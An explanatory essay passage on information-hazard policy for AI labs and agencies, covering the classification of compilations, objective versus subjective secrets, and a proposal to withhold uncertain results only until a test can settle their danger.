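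*Classification of Compilations of Information* describes what can happen when officials guard a collection but none of the pieces in it. The Defense Department had classified an index of research reports whose titles were all unclassified. In 1976 a federal court ordered it to release the unclassified entries, which meant every title, so the department released the whole index.

The approach works much less well when the secret's holder controls few of the pieces. An AI lab, for example, may control two of seven pieces, while universities and competitors are free to publish the other five at any time.

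It also assumes that people learn a secret by reading it. Quist distinguished subjective secrets, such as a war plan, from objective secrets, which include most technical information. Anyone with the right equipment can discover by experiment how a material or a training method behaves, which is not true of a war plan. If a rival can measure the missing piece, withholding it only forces them to do the measurement themselves.

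### When the answers are uncertain

Many of the numbers in a real case will be guesses, and a lab or agency then has good reasons to guard more. Nobody can take back a publication, and a paper that doesn't help today's models work out a secret may help a model in 2028 do so. Strong protection also takes a long time to build, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might one day need level 4 or 5 to start planning buildings and staff vetting now.

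But every case involves some uncertainty, so a rule of guarding whatever is uncertain would cover nearly everything a lab produces. It would also hold back defenders, who in Commey's example have fewer other ways to get the same capability than sophisticated attackers do. And it would give labs an excuse to hide bad news. A lab that found a dangerous flaw in its own model could withhold the finding as hazardous when its real reason was embarrassment. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop warned that, without some protection from liability, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would make others more aware of a risk.

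A reasonable compromise is to guard an uncertain result only for as long as it takes to find out more. If a two-week model test would settle whether a paper reveals a dangerous method, waiting for the test does little harm. If nobody can name a fact that would change the decision, or a date by which someone will know it, the wait could go on indefinitely and needs a stronger justification. For an algorithmic insight, the worst outcome is usually the loss of a few months' lead, so the lab should lean towards the less burdensome measure. If a result could help someone kill a great many people, the lab should lean towards waiting and meanwhile tell the people who can build a defence.
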